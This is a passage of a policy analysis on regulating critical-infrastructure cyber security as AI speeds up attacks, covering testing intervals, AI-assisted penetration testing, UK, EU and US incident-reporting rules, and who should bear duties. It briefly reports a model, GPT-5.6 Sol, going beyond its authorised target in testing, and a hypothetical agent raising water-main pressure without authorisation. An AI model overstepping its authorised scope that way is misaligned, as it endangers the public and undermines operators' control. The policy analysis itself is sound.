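### Three years is a long time

The ECB attributes the three-year norm to the cost of the tests and the resources they need. The interval is not based on how quickly attackers change.

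In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models can complete, measured in an expert's working time, doubles every 8 months. If that rate held, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(36/8), or about 23, between tests 36 months apart. With AISI's February 2026 estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, the factor would be about 200.

| Months between tests | Growth if length doubles every 8 months | Growth if length doubles every 4.7 months |
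|---|---|---|
| 36 | 23-fold | 202-fold |
| 12 | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 6 | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |

A regulator can also use the formula to work out how often to test. To limit growth between tests to fourfold, it would need to test every 2T months, which is every 16 months on the slower estimate and about every nine on the faster one.

If a bank takes all the time it is allowed and the authority checks the reports immediately, the plan for fixing the weaknesses arrives 30 weeks after the test attack begins. By then, on the slower estimate, the length of task that AI models can complete will have almost doubled since the intelligence company described the attackers.

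Suppose the best models can do one-hour tasks when a test takes place and 23-hour tasks three years later. This doesn't mean that a bank is 23 times more likely to suffer a breach, because AISI's exercises have a solution and nobody defends them, while a real network may have no usable route or may have staff who notice the attempt. An operator with a default password that takes ten minutes to find was exposed all along, and one whose easiest route would take an expert 200 hours is still out of reach. But if the easiest route would take ten hours, an attack that failed in the test might now succeed, and the operator can't tell this from its old report.

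The formula also assumes steady growth, but models have recently improved faster than AISI's trends implied. It gives a reasonable estimate of how soon an operator should stop relying on a failed attack as evidence of security, but it is a poor measure of how much danger the operator is in.

### Testers with current models

More frequent tests help only if the testers resemble current attackers. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, said jointly that frontier AI models could already hack better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled practitioner. Testers who don't use such models are therefore imitating outdated attackers. The three institutions asked firms to find and fix flaws more quickly, but their statement isn't intended to create new expectations, so firms can't infer from it that their tests should change.

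Most testers now use AI. CREST, an industry body that accredits testing companies, surveyed 26 providers of threat-led tests and found that 81% had gone beyond experimenting with it, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*. They use it most for writing reports, then for reconnaissance and preparation. Of those using it to imitate particular attackers, 86% said their imitations had become more accurate. However, these companies were judging their own work, and AI imitations can be generic, making one criminal group look much like another.

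None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question let AI carry out test activities autonomously. This is understandable on a bank's live systems, but it makes the test less realistic because a real attacker doesn't wait for approval. If GPT-6.2 Astra had needed a tester's approval for 50 steps of its typical 15-hour attack, at 20 minutes each, the approvals would have added almost 17 hours. An attack that fits into one night would have taken about 32 hours, or longer if the tester approved steps only in office hours. Northmere's staff might catch the slower attack on the first morning and wrongly conclude that they would have caught the faster one.

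According to Pogorelec, CREST recommends that testers record such delays and consider how they affect the conclusions, which is a minimum. It would be better to let an agent run unattended overnight in the office network, behind technical barriers that keep it away from everything else. Instructions to the agent are not enough, because GPT-5.6 Sol frequently went beyond its authorised target when OpenAI tested it without safeguards, and testers often want a model with fewer safeguards.

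The EU's rules already allow such a scenario, since one of a test's three or more scenarios can involve a fictional attacker. A bank could use it to imitate the poorly funded but skilled group that the present tiers leave out. The other scenarios would still imitate patient intruders, who are better suited to a 12-week test. An operator needs to know whether it can catch both, because an alert that detects rapid activity may miss an attacker who does one thing a week.

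### Continuous testing and the government pilots

A full threat-led test every nine months would be impractical for most operators. Repeating every part that often would also be wasteful, since help desk procedures don't change each time a company releases an AI model. Automated tests can cover some of the gap between full tests.

Britain has tried one form of this testing on its own software. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that two pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities. The pilots covered 548 code repositories (where a service's source code is stored) in 18 departments, an average of about 2.5 vulnerabilities per repository. The government announced an urgent extension of the programme, focused on the highest-risk systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls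 the pilots' findings "potential cyber vulnerabilities", which is probably more accurate because the government has not published how many of the 1,352 an attacker could have used.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first pilot in more detail. Staff from nine organisations met every week for a month to examine public government code with frontier models. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding, not counting their own time. Some findings were already known and other measures made them harmless. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

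One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, with each agent checking the previous one's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after discovering a back-up mechanism. Another team gave the models the results of ordinary scanning tools and had them work out how an attacker could combine several small flaws. The models could follow a weakness from one service to another, which traditional scanners can't do. One flaw discovered in a repository behind an important digital service let a stranger run code on the system that builds the software by posting a specially written comment on a proposed change. An attacker might then have stolen access keys and tampered with the repository.

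People still checked everything important. The agents produced candidate findings much faster than people could confirm them, and confirmed flaws still had to wait for someone to write and install a fix. An operator that starts automated testing without adding staff to handle the results may end up with only a longer list of known flaws.

The pilots are good evidence that government can find software flaws cheaply, but weaker evidence for operators like Northmere, which buys most of its software and can't see the source code. They also didn't test whether anyone would notice an attack. Configuration tests are closer to what Northmere needs. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the exercise that found the five-step path to other users' data. The exercise took two weeks and was run on the institute's own live research platform.

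Northmere could begin by running an agent against its office network every month, starting from an ordinary employee's account. It could also trigger a harmless alert at an unannounced hour and record how long a person takes to respond. Staff who see test alerts every month may assume that a real one is another test, so Northmere would need a rule that everyone treats an alert as genuine until one of the few people who know the schedule confirms otherwise. Those people would have to be available at night.

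### When a new class of model appears

Monthly tests with an old model would miss a sudden improvement such as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network. An operator who tested with the older model could have seen it fail and been wrongly reassured.

A regulator could require a retest whenever a model succeeds reliably on a government test that all earlier models failed. AISI already runs the tests, so the regulator would only need to decide which results trigger a retest. CBEST doesn't clearly allow for this. Regulators can request a test after "an incident or other events", but the purpose is to support and check repairs after an incident, and a new model is a different sort of event.

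The retest could be much smaller than the original. Testers already keep a record of what they tried, since they have to replay the attack with the defenders afterwards. If they also listed each point where they got stuck, a new model could start from those points. At Northmere, testers might give an agent an office login and see whether it could now get into the buffer zone between the office and the plant. The operator would need to repeat the steps that succeeded last time only if it wanted to check its repairs.

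Some new models don't justify a full retest. A model that is better at writing deceptive emails doesn't make a firewall weaker, but one that is better at finding unknown flaws might affect the security of every device on the internet. The regulator should say which parts of the last test a new model has put in doubt, or operators will pay for a full exercise each time.

### Testing around live plant

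Testers can break the equipment they are trying to protect. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a case where testers hired to examine a gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected to its control system. The control system locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours. In another case, somebody sent a simple signal across a factory network to list the devices on it, and a nine-foot robotic arm that had been on standby swung round.

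The European rules were written with banks in mind, and European Commission officials already warn in them that tests can crash or damage live systems. A bank can often restore its data from a back-up, but a water company can't take back water it has already sent out with too much chlorine in it.

Operators can avoid most of the danger by not attacking the live plant. Testers can attack the real office network and stop at the buffer zone once they have shown that they could log in to the server there. Engineers then try the rest of the attack on a replica. Northmere is replacing its oldest controllers, so it could keep some of them for the replica. On the plant's network, testers can copy and analyse traffic without sending anything. This shows which devices communicate with each other and often which software they run, but it can't prove that an attack would work.

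A replica never exactly matches the plant. It may lack a setting that an engineer changed ten years ago, or a forgotten modem. Testers can look for these differences on the live equipment during the annual shutdown, when a crash does least harm. Northmere's staff could also practise running a site by hand during the shutdown, so that a mistake wouldn't interrupt the supply.

Testers should not run autonomous agents in the live plant, at least for now. Agents are useful because they try many things quickly, but on old controllers any one of those attempts might stop a pump. Keeping agents out makes the test less realistic, but that is tolerable because an operator like Northmere mainly needs to know whether an intruder can reach the plant.

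### Testers, secrets and access to models

A European test requires at least three external testers for at least 12 weeks, or 36 person-weeks if they work on nothing else. At that rate, testing 100 operators a year would take 3,600 person-weeks, or about 80 people working 45 weeks each. The latest CBEST report covers 13 tests. Few people who know how to attack a bank also know how a water treatment plant operates.

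AI should reduce the work each test takes. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that the latest models were making penetration testing and attack simulation available to more people within government. But inexperienced people with powerful tools should not test a pumping station. In July, CREST introduced an optional accreditation for AI-assisted penetration testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. CREST lists its requirements for AI in threat-led testing as "coming soon", so regulators can't yet rely on them.

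Sharing tests would help more quickly. EU rules let several financial firms join one pooled test that includes a supplier they all use. If Northmere's pump supplier serves a dozen water companies, a single test of its remote connections would be useful to them all. The EU rules require significant banks to hire outside testers, but other financial firms can use their own staff if they bring in outsiders for every third test. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testing companies between CBESTs, because different companies use different methods. Changing will help less if the testing companies all come to rely on the same AI model.

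Testing also produces a list of working ways into an operator's systems, and a tester who uses a commercial model may send that list to an AI company. In CREST's survey, 92% of providers thought sending client information to an outside AI service required the client's explicit approval. The government's first pilot avoided much of this problem by using code that was already public, but departments will have to deal with it in the next phase, which will include private code.

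Testers can instead run an open-weight model on their own computers, which keeps the findings in-house. AISI found that such models trail the best closed ones by some months, so this test would be slightly out of date. That matters less if the aim is to imitate a small criminal group, which might well be using the same model. To imitate a more capable attacker, testers could use a closed model, and the operator could agree with the AI company on how long it keeps the data, where it processes them and whether it may use them for training.

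Access to the strongest models is uneven, since OpenAI reserves its more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for vetted professionals. LRQA's *The Defender’s Window*, from a company that sells security testing, examines which organisations such schemes include and exclude. A large bank's testers will probably qualify. Northmere might use a small local firm that doesn't, and its testers would then be restricted by safeguards that its attackers had bypassed.

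The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it, and that several models near the frontier performed about equally well at scanning code. A small firm can therefore do useful code and configuration checks without special access. For a full attack on a network, the gap between models can be much larger, as AISI's results with Sol and Astra show. AISI gets access to the most powerful models before release, according to Narayan, but it has only a little over 100 technical specialists and its job is to test models. The NCSC might be better placed to run the strongest models for small operators' testers, if the AI companies agreed. The NCSC would then hold the findings, and operators might be reluctant to share them unless they knew whether their regulator would see them.

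## What must be reported, when and to whom

Regulators need to hear about attacks because a group that breaks into one water company on Monday may try another on Wednesday. They depend mostly on operators to report attacks.

A reporting duty sets out which events an operator must report, how soon, what the report must include and who receives it. Under Britain's 2018 regulations, Northmere Water, the invented company from the earlier sections, must report to its regulator any incident that has a significant impact on the continuity of its water supply. It has 72 hours from becoming aware of the incident. If Northmere found that an intruder had spent a year inside its pump controls without changing anything, it could lawfully remove the intruder without telling anyone.

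*Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Foot Anstey, gives the example of criminals who get into a hospital's systems and wait before locking staff out. The hospital has nothing to report until the lockout begins.

### Reporting laws in Britain, the EU and the United States

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring British reporting rules close to the EU's. The American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, works differently.

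| | Britain now | The UK Bill | EU (NIS2) | US act of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant impact on the continuity of the service | Significant impact, actual or likely | Severe disruption, financial loss or damage to others, actual or possible | A substantial incident that has actually happened |
| First report | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
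| Later reports | No fixed stage | Full report at 72 hours | Fuller report at 72 hours, final report a month later | Updates when there is substantial new information |
| Recipient | Sector regulator | Sector regulator and the NCSC | National authority or response team | CISA |

Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the Bill covers fewer organisations than NIS2 and is less prescriptive about security measures. But a company that can meet the reporting deadlines of one can probably meet those of the other.

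The EU requires different information at each stage. The 24-hour warning need only indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. The 72-hour report adds a first assessment of severity and any technical traces of the attacker. The operator explains the likely root cause in the final report, a month later. This order makes sense because a company seldom knows how an intruder got in while it is still trying to remove them.

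EU companies complain about having to report one attack several times, for example to a cyber authority, a financial supervisor and a data protection regulator. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal, run by the EU's cyber security agency, that would pass one report to every authority that needs it. The plan would change where companies send reports more than which incidents they report, although it would relax the rules on personal data breaches. It would do little for companies that operate in both the EU and the UK, because they would still have to report to British regulators. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes many heads of security as already dealing with both sets of rules.

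Since 11 September 2026, a separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has also required makers of software and hardware to report within 24 hours any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting (Daws, 2026, *How the EU Cyber Resilience Act governs supply chain security*). If the maker of Northmere's remote login device sells it in the EU, European authorities should hear about such a flaw even if Northmere never notices that anyone exploited it.

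The American act leaves the details to CISA. The rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would cover water systems serving more than 3,300 people, which would easily include a company of Northmere's size. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule and set a new target of May 2026. Nobody has to report under the act until a final rule takes effect, so American operators should check the rule's status before they plan around the 72-hour reporting deadline.

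### "Capable of" and "likely to"

Under the Bill, an operator must report an event only if it passes two tests. Lawyers often summarise the requirement more simply, as a duty to report incidents that could have a significant impact.

To be reportable, an event must first be an "incident". The 2018 regulations define an incident as an event with an actual adverse effect on the security of an operator's systems, and the Bill adds events "capable of having" such an effect. The incident must also be serious enough to report, which for most operators means that it has had, is having or is likely to have a significant impact. An event that was only capable of causing serious harm is therefore an incident under the Bill, but the operator may not have to report it.

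Baroness Neville-Jones proposed an amendment to narrow the first test by replacing "capable of having" with "likely to have" (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). She argued that this would align the definition with the Bill's likelihood tests for reporting. The change would have made the wording more consistent, but it would have spared operators few reports because the second test already excludes unlikely harms. It might also have weakened the duty to prevent incidents, which uses the same definition.

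Her second amendment mattered more. For data centres, the Bill also covers an incident that "could have had" a significant impact, and she proposed deleting those words. They are the closest the reporting clause comes to requiring reports of near misses. Without them, a data centre that caught an intruder just before the power went off could decide that harm was no longer likely and not report the incident.

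It is already unclear when other companies must report an intrusion. Suppose Northmere finds an intruder in its office network at 9am, judges that they are likely to reach the pumps, and gets them out by noon. It is unclear whether Northmere must still report the intrusion at 12.05pm. It is also unclear what "likely" means. If it means more likely than not, a company that saw a 30% chance of an intruder cutting off 600,000 customers would not have to report it, though its regulator would surely want to know.

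In September the government widened the second test again by adding to the data that providers must consider when deciding whether an incident is reportable, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

### Trying out the triggers on Northmere

Consider four events in one bad month at Northmere:

- Staff find an intruder in the office network with an administrator's password, and remove them before they reach the plant.
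- Automated programs probe the remote login device 40,000 times in a night, and none gets in.
- The pump supplier discovers that someone has stolen its customers' passwords, including Northmere's. Nobody knows whether the thief has used them.
- An AI agent that Northmere uses to save electricity raises the pressure in a water main at 2.10am. An engineer notices at 6am and reverses the change before a pipe bursts.

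| Event | Harm done | Harm likely | Harm possible | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder in the office | No | Until staff remove them | Yes | Yes |
| Mass scanning | No | No | Arguably | Only if the definition is loose |
| Supplier's stolen passwords | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if Northmere closes the connection in time |
| AI agent's change | No | Until the engineer reverses it | Yes | Yes |

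The 2018 regulations require a report only when there is actual harm, so the regulator would not learn of any of the four cases. That is a poor result, particularly for the stolen passwords, because other water companies probably use the same supplier.

Scanning is the strongest argument against the widest reporting triggers. Every device on the internet receives automated probes all day, and the NCSC would learn almost nothing from reports of them. Detailed EU rules for cloud providers, data centres and similar companies avoid this problem by defining significant incidents to include successful, apparently malicious and unauthorised access that is capable of causing severe disruption. Because the access has to succeed, the definition excludes scanning but still covers the intruder. It would miss the other two events, since nobody has yet used the stolen passwords on Northmere's systems and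 the agent had no malicious purpose. A British rule could add them by covering any loss of control over credentials that give access to an operator's plant, and any unauthorised change to a plant setting.

The supplier case also raises the question of who reports. During the Commons committee stage, the Conservative MP Lincoln Jopp asked whether a hospital must report when the company managing its IT has a reportable event, or whether only the company must, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). Both reports would be useful, because the supplier knows how the passwords got out and which customers they belong to, while Northmere knows that its password opens a permanent connection to the pumps. Under the proposed American rule, an operator would have to report unauthorised access to its systems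 through a compromised supplier, even if the access caused no disruption.

The AI agent's change can count as a reportable incident even if no attacker was involved. The British regulations already cover equipment failure and human error, so a regulator could treat a faulty agent in the same way. However, Northmere's engineers might record the change as a pressure fault and never tell the security team. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* summarises guidance from the NCSC and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which warns that agents can interpret instructions in unexpected ways and that it may be harder to identify when and how something went wrong. Unless Northmere logs every change the agent makes and the instruction that led to it, its report could contain little more than a time and a pressure reading.

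### When the clock starts

The 24 hours start when the operator becomes aware of the incident, which may be long after the attack begins. In the earlier example, an attacker gets into Northmere's office network at 5pm on a Friday and, at GPT-6.2 Astra's pace, finishes by Saturday morning. If staff discover the attack as soon as they return at 8am on Monday, 63 hours after it began, their first report is due at 8am on Tuesday and the full one at 8am on Thursday.

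Northmere would comply with the law even though its first report arrived 87 hours after the attack began. In that time, an attacker working at the same pace could have finished attacks on five companies, one after another. An attacker who targeted thirty companies in parallel would have finished all of them by Saturday morning.

A shorter reporting deadline would help much less than faster detection. If the Bill required a report within an hour, the regulator would still not hear from Northmere until 9am on Monday, 64 hours after the attack began. If Northmere had noticed the intruder at midnight on Friday, even a 24-hour deadline would get the report to the regulator by Saturday night.

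A reporting deadline that runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident also rewards weak monitoring. A company with no night staff becomes aware later than one that monitors properly, so it can report later. Regulators could remove some of this advantage by treating an operator as aware when its own software raises a serious alert, whether or not anyone has read it. This would put pressure on companies like Northmere, but it would be harsh on small operators with badly tuned software, so the rule would have to define a serious alert narrowly.

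A 24-hour notice mainly helps other operators, because the company that sends it has to respond to the attack anyway. It helps them more if attackers move from company to company. Suppose a group attacks water companies one at a time, and each attempt has a 10% chance of causing harm. If companies report only harm, the regulator will hear about the group after ten attacks on average. If companies also notice and report half of the failed attempts, the chance that each attack is reported rises to 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), and the regulator will hear after about two. Near-miss reports are therefore most useful against an attacker who attacks companies one at a time, and much less useful against one who attacks them all on the same night.

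### Whether operators are ready

Only one in ten British IT, compliance and security professionals surveyed by VinciWorks felt confident that their organisation could meet the 24-hour deadline, according to SC Media UK's *UK organizations lack confidence in meeting new 24-hour cyber incident reporting deadline*. VinciWorks sells compliance training, so it has a reason to find people unprepared. SC Media UK does not give the sample size or say how many respondents work for organisations that the Bill covers.

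The survey also found that 38% had never tested their reporting processes. This is better evidence than the confidence figure, because people know whether they have run a test but can only guess how they would do in a real incident. The lack of testing is also easy to fix.

Northmere could hold a drill by sending its duty manager a fake alert at 4.45pm on a Friday. The first notice would be due on Saturday afternoon, and somebody would have to know who may sign it, which regulator's form to use and whom to ring at the NCSC. The notice would take perhaps half an hour to write if it required only a contact, the affected service, the time of discovery, and whether the attacker was still inside or had reached the plant. It would take much longer if lawyers had to approve every sentence, so Northmere should settle the wording in advance. The 72-hour report is more demanding because it needs the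 same staff who are rebuilding the computers.

### Who hears about it

Under the Bill, operators would report to both their regulator and the NCSC, according to Cyber Exchange's *Government introduces the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025). This is better than relying on the regulator to forward reports, because the NCSC can compare a water company's report with a hospital's. If the attackers also copied customers' billing records, Northmere would have to tell the Information Commissioner under data protection law.

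Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed replacing the twelve regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience. That would simplify reporting for companies with several regulators. It would help Northmere less, because Northmere can notify both its recipients in one email.

Data centres, digital service providers and IT management companies would also have to notify customers who are likely to be affected. Northmere would therefore be notified if an attack on its IT management company was likely to affect it. The duty does not extend to operators of essential services, so Northmere would not have to tell its own customers about an intrusion.

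Reports may also go abroad. In October the government proposed restricting international information sharing under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance, according to Telecompaper. The limits matter for how candidly operators report, since a report may describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed.

### The argument over AI incidents

The first attempt to add AI to the reporting duty came on 5 February 2026, when Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved an amendment in committee without supporting it. It was the first of a group that Iqbal Mohamed, an MP, had tabled. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) has the full text and the debate.

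One amendment would have required operators, when deciding whether an incident was significant enough to report, to consider whether it involved "failure modes not previously observed" in their sector that materially involved a machine-learning system. These included failures whose impact had been prevented, so the amendment would have covered some near misses. Another would have required reports to include details of any such system and its part in the incident. A third would have given the national response team, which is part of the NCSC, 72 hours to share the technical information with AISI.

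PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, had proposed almost the same wording in written evidence the month before. It noted that operators judge an incident's significance by the extent and duration of the disruption, the number of users and the area affected. If a machine-learning system at one power company failed in a way nobody had seen before, and few customers noticed, the regulator would file it as a minor incident. The same model could then fail at other companies, perhaps where it controls something more important. PauseAI UK argued that a flag for machine learning would let AISI spot the pattern after the first failure.

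The argument is persuasive when applied to Northmere's agent, but the proposed trigger would have been hard to use because Northmere can't know which failures other water companies have seen. PauseAI UK expected regulators to share a register of known failures and wanted operators to report whenever they were in doubt. No such register existed, so operators would have been in doubt nearly every time in the first years.

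PauseAI UK was mainly concerned with operators' own systems going wrong, but MPs seem to have discussed a different problem as well. Spencer spoke largely about attackers using AI, and suggested that the purpose was to collect data on where AI had posed a security risk. Reporting that an AI agent running a pump had gone wrong would need different forms and evidence from reporting that an attacker had used a chatbot.

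Narayan, the minister, replied that the Bill specified no risk factors for reporting, and that naming one would put "an undue priority" on it. He called the Bill "technology-agnostic", and Mohamed's amendment was withdrawn without a vote. Narayan's objection is reasonable when applied to what triggers a report, since a failure that cuts off a town is equally serious whatever software caused it. It is much weaker when applied to what a report must contain, because asking what kind of system failed gives no priority to AI, and investigators will need the answer anyway.

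By the autumn the government had changed its mind, and on 12 October Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the regime could deal better with AI cyber risks and with loss of control, meaning AI systems acting beyond their instructions. He said they were looking at, for example, how to identify and report near misses, reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and understand AI incidents properly so that others could learn from them. The government was also planning its response to AI agents that cause serious harm, which will depend on somebody reporting the harm quickly.

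The government's amendment of 19 October, which is meant to help it learn from AI incidents, is much closer to the last of Narayan's examples than to the first. Later regulations will set the details, so operators do not yet know whether they will have to report near misses or what they will have to say about AI on a form. The amendment probably survived the rest of its passage through Parliament, since the government proposed it and the Commons rejected only one Lords amendment in November.

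Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require tests of their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. These powers go well beyond collecting incident reports and raise the separate question of whether AI developers should be regulated. Smith also complains that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left peers and MPs perhaps one real chance to examine it. This second complaint is stronger because Parliament can normally approve or reject regulations but not amend them, so MPs who dislike a definition of "AI incident" will have no easy way to change it.

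Lord Clement-Jones wanted the government to go further. His proposal for emergency powers to shut down AI systems, which is on the UK Parliament list, also called for a report to Parliament every six months on the causes of AI emergencies.

### Telling whether AI was used

A rule about AI incidents works only if someone can recognise one. A decent log will show when Northmere's own agent changes a setting. But when an intruder uses AI, Northmere will see only what the intruder did on its network, and a command looks the same whether a person or a model chose it.

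Some clues suggest that an attacker used AI. Commands may arrive faster than anyone could type them, or continue for 15 hours without a pause. An attacker may try invented login details, as Claude did during the 2025 spying campaign. Scripts sometimes contain telltale comments or the address of an AI service. None of these is conclusive, because ordinary automated tools are also fast, and a careful attacker can slow a model down or tidy its code. The Mexican case is unusually clear only because a security company recovered the attacker's materials.

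If the form asks only whether AI was used, the resulting statistics could be badly misleading. Suppose attackers use AI in 40 of every 100 reported attacks. Operators recognise it in ten of those and wrongly suspect it in three of the other 60, so the official figure is 13%. The next year, attackers use AI just as often, but better training helps operators recognise it in 20 of the 40. The official figure rises to 23%, and a minister could wrongly announce that AI attacks have nearly doubled.

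Regulators would learn more by asking for facts that an operator can observe than by asking whether the attacker used AI. These facts include the time from the first login to the attacker's first use of an administrator account, the longest pause in the attacker's activity and the number of machines the attacker used at once. Analysts could then track changes in attackers' speed without deciding what caused them in each case. A form could still have a question about AI, with "suspected", "no sign of it" and "nobody checked" as separate answers. Operators should be able to change their answer later, since the evidence usually appears after the first 72 hours.

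### Coping with more reports

A broad definition of a near miss could produce more reports than regulators can handle. If 1,000 operators each reported 20 near misses a year, and an official spent four hours on each, the work would take 80,000 hours, or about 50 full-time staff. If a near miss counted only when an attacker had got in, and each operator had one a year, the work would take two or three staff. The workload therefore depends more on how a near miss is defined than on whether near misses must be reported. Regulators who can't keep up with the reports also lose much of the benefit, because a warning read a month late may come too late to help.

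Machine-readable reports would reduce the work. Security companies already exchange threat data in STIX, a standard format that lets software process details such as internet addresses, malicious files and attackers' methods. Northmere's monitoring software could send these reports automatically, and the NCSC's software could detect within minutes that eleven water companies had reported the same address. Staff would then read the eleven reports together.

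American experience suggests that an automated exchange of this kind may achieve less than hoped. CISA has run one since 2016, and the volume of information shared through it fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. AI also makes simple matching less effective, since a model can write a different script for each victim. Matching on behaviour, such as the order in which an attacker searches a network, should stay useful for longer but is harder to automate.

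Grouping reports would also help with a weakness in the Bill's significance test, which is based on the effects of one incident on one service. If thirty small companies each suffer a minor intrusion in the same week, each may correctly conclude that its own is insignificant. Only a body that hears about all thirty can see that one group is probably behind them.

### Reporting without fear

Reporting a near miss often means admitting a security failure. If Northmere reports that someone nearly reached its pumps through the supplier's permanent connection, it tells its regulator that the connection exists and lacks proper controls. The regulator could then fine Northmere. Nobody outside Northmere knows about the event, so its lawyers may well advise against reporting it.

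Baroness Morgan of Cotes proposed letting regulators fine senior executives for a company's failure to comply or report, if the executives had agreed to the failure or caused it by neglect. The threat of a fine might make executives report obvious incidents promptly, but it might also make them less willing to report a near miss that showed they had neglected something.

American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by letting pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator does not use the reports for enforcement, and it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots probably report in large numbers because doing so can protect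 them from penalties.

The NCSC could collect reports of near misses, as NASA does in aviation, because it is not a regulator. But reports under the Bill go to the NCSC and the regulator at the same time, so a protected scheme for near misses would need a separate route. The NCSC would share the attacker's method but not the company's name.

A serious objection is that the NCSC might learn that Northmere's pumps were open to anyone with a stolen password and be unable to tell the Drinking Water Inspectorate. A deadline could deal with most of this. Northmere would keep its protection only if it fixed the connection within, say, 60 days. The Inspectorate could also still act on anything its own inspectors found, so reporting a weakness wouldn't rule out a penalty for it.

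Other laws protect reports in more modest ways. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. The American act goes further by generally barring government agencies from taking enforcement action against a company based on information obtained solely through its report. EU law also defines near misses and lets organisations report them voluntarily, though voluntary reporting depends even more on trust.

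### Matching reports with AI companies' records

An AI company can sometimes see parts of an attack that the victim can't. Anthropic's records contained the requests behind the 2025 campaign, while each of the roughly thirty targets saw at most its own part. If Northmere reported when an intruder was active, which addresses they used and what their scripts contained, the NCSC could ask AI companies to search their records for the same times, addresses or fragments of code. A match would be far more reliable evidence of AI use than an operator's guess. It might also identify other companies that the same customer had targeted, including some that didn't know it yet.

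AI companies would have to keep usable records for months, because many intruders stay hidden that long. Searches would need legal limits, since the records include the private conversations of people who have nothing to do with the attack. The NCSC could reduce the loss of privacy by sending a narrow query and receiving only the matching sessions. A search might still miss an attacker who hides the victim's name from the model or spreads the work over several accounts.

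The largest gap is open-weight models, which leave no such records. Because of them, a failed search could never show that an attacker worked without AI. As these models catch up with the best closed ones, more searches will probably fail, and the observable facts in operators' reports will matter more.

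## Who should carry the new duties

Almost every duty discussed so far would fall on the operator, mainly because the law already regulates operators. But operators aren't always best placed to reduce the risk. Northmere Water, the invented company from the earlier sections, can restrict its pump supplier's access within a month, but it can't rewrite the software in its pump controllers or control who uses an AI model to search that software for flaws.

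The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In cyber security, that party may have no money or be in a country where no regulator can reach it. Legislators therefore have to ask who controls the risk, who can pay, and who a regulator could hold to a duty.

| | Control over the risk | Ability to pay | Enforceability |
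|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | High over its own network, none over flaws in what it buys | From ample to almost nothing | Good where a regulator already inspects it |
| Supplier with access to operators | High over its own staff and passwords | Usually better than a small customer's | By contract, or by a regulator with power over suppliers |
| Maker of software or equipment | Can fix a flaw for every customer at once | High at large companies, very low for volunteers | Good if a country can block sales |
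| AI developer | Substantial over models it hosts, almost none over models people have downloaded | High at the leading companies | Weak over foreign companies |
| State | Can warn, test and prosecute, but can't run a plant | Highest | Mostly political |

Northmere's own weaknesses mostly belong in the first row, and it can afford to fix them. Four more security staff at £70,000 each would cost £280,000 a year, or 47p for each of its 600,000 customers. For an operator with a few thousand customers, the same staff would cost far more per customer.

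### Small American water utilities

The Environmental Protection Agency counts about 50,000 community water systems in the United States, and more than nine in ten serve fewer than 10,000 people. Many have only one or two employees.

Suppose a town water utility has 1,200 connections, each paying $50 a month. Its income is $720,000 a year, which also has to cover chemicals, electricity and new pipes. One security specialist at $120,000 a year would take a sixth of that income and add about $8.30 to each monthly bill. If 40 utilities of this size shared a team costing $720,000 a year, each would pay $18,000, or $1.25 a month per connection. That looks affordable, but 40 town councils would have to agree to it, and somebody local would still have to drive to the pump house when the team saw something wrong.

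A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify every five years that they have. Most systems are too small to be covered. In May 2024 the EPA warned that over 70% of the utilities it had inspected since September 2023 were breaking some part of the law. Some had never changed default passwords, and others had a single login for all their staff. These faults cost almost nothing to fix, so lack of money is only part of the problem. A utility with two employees may have nobody responsible for finding them.

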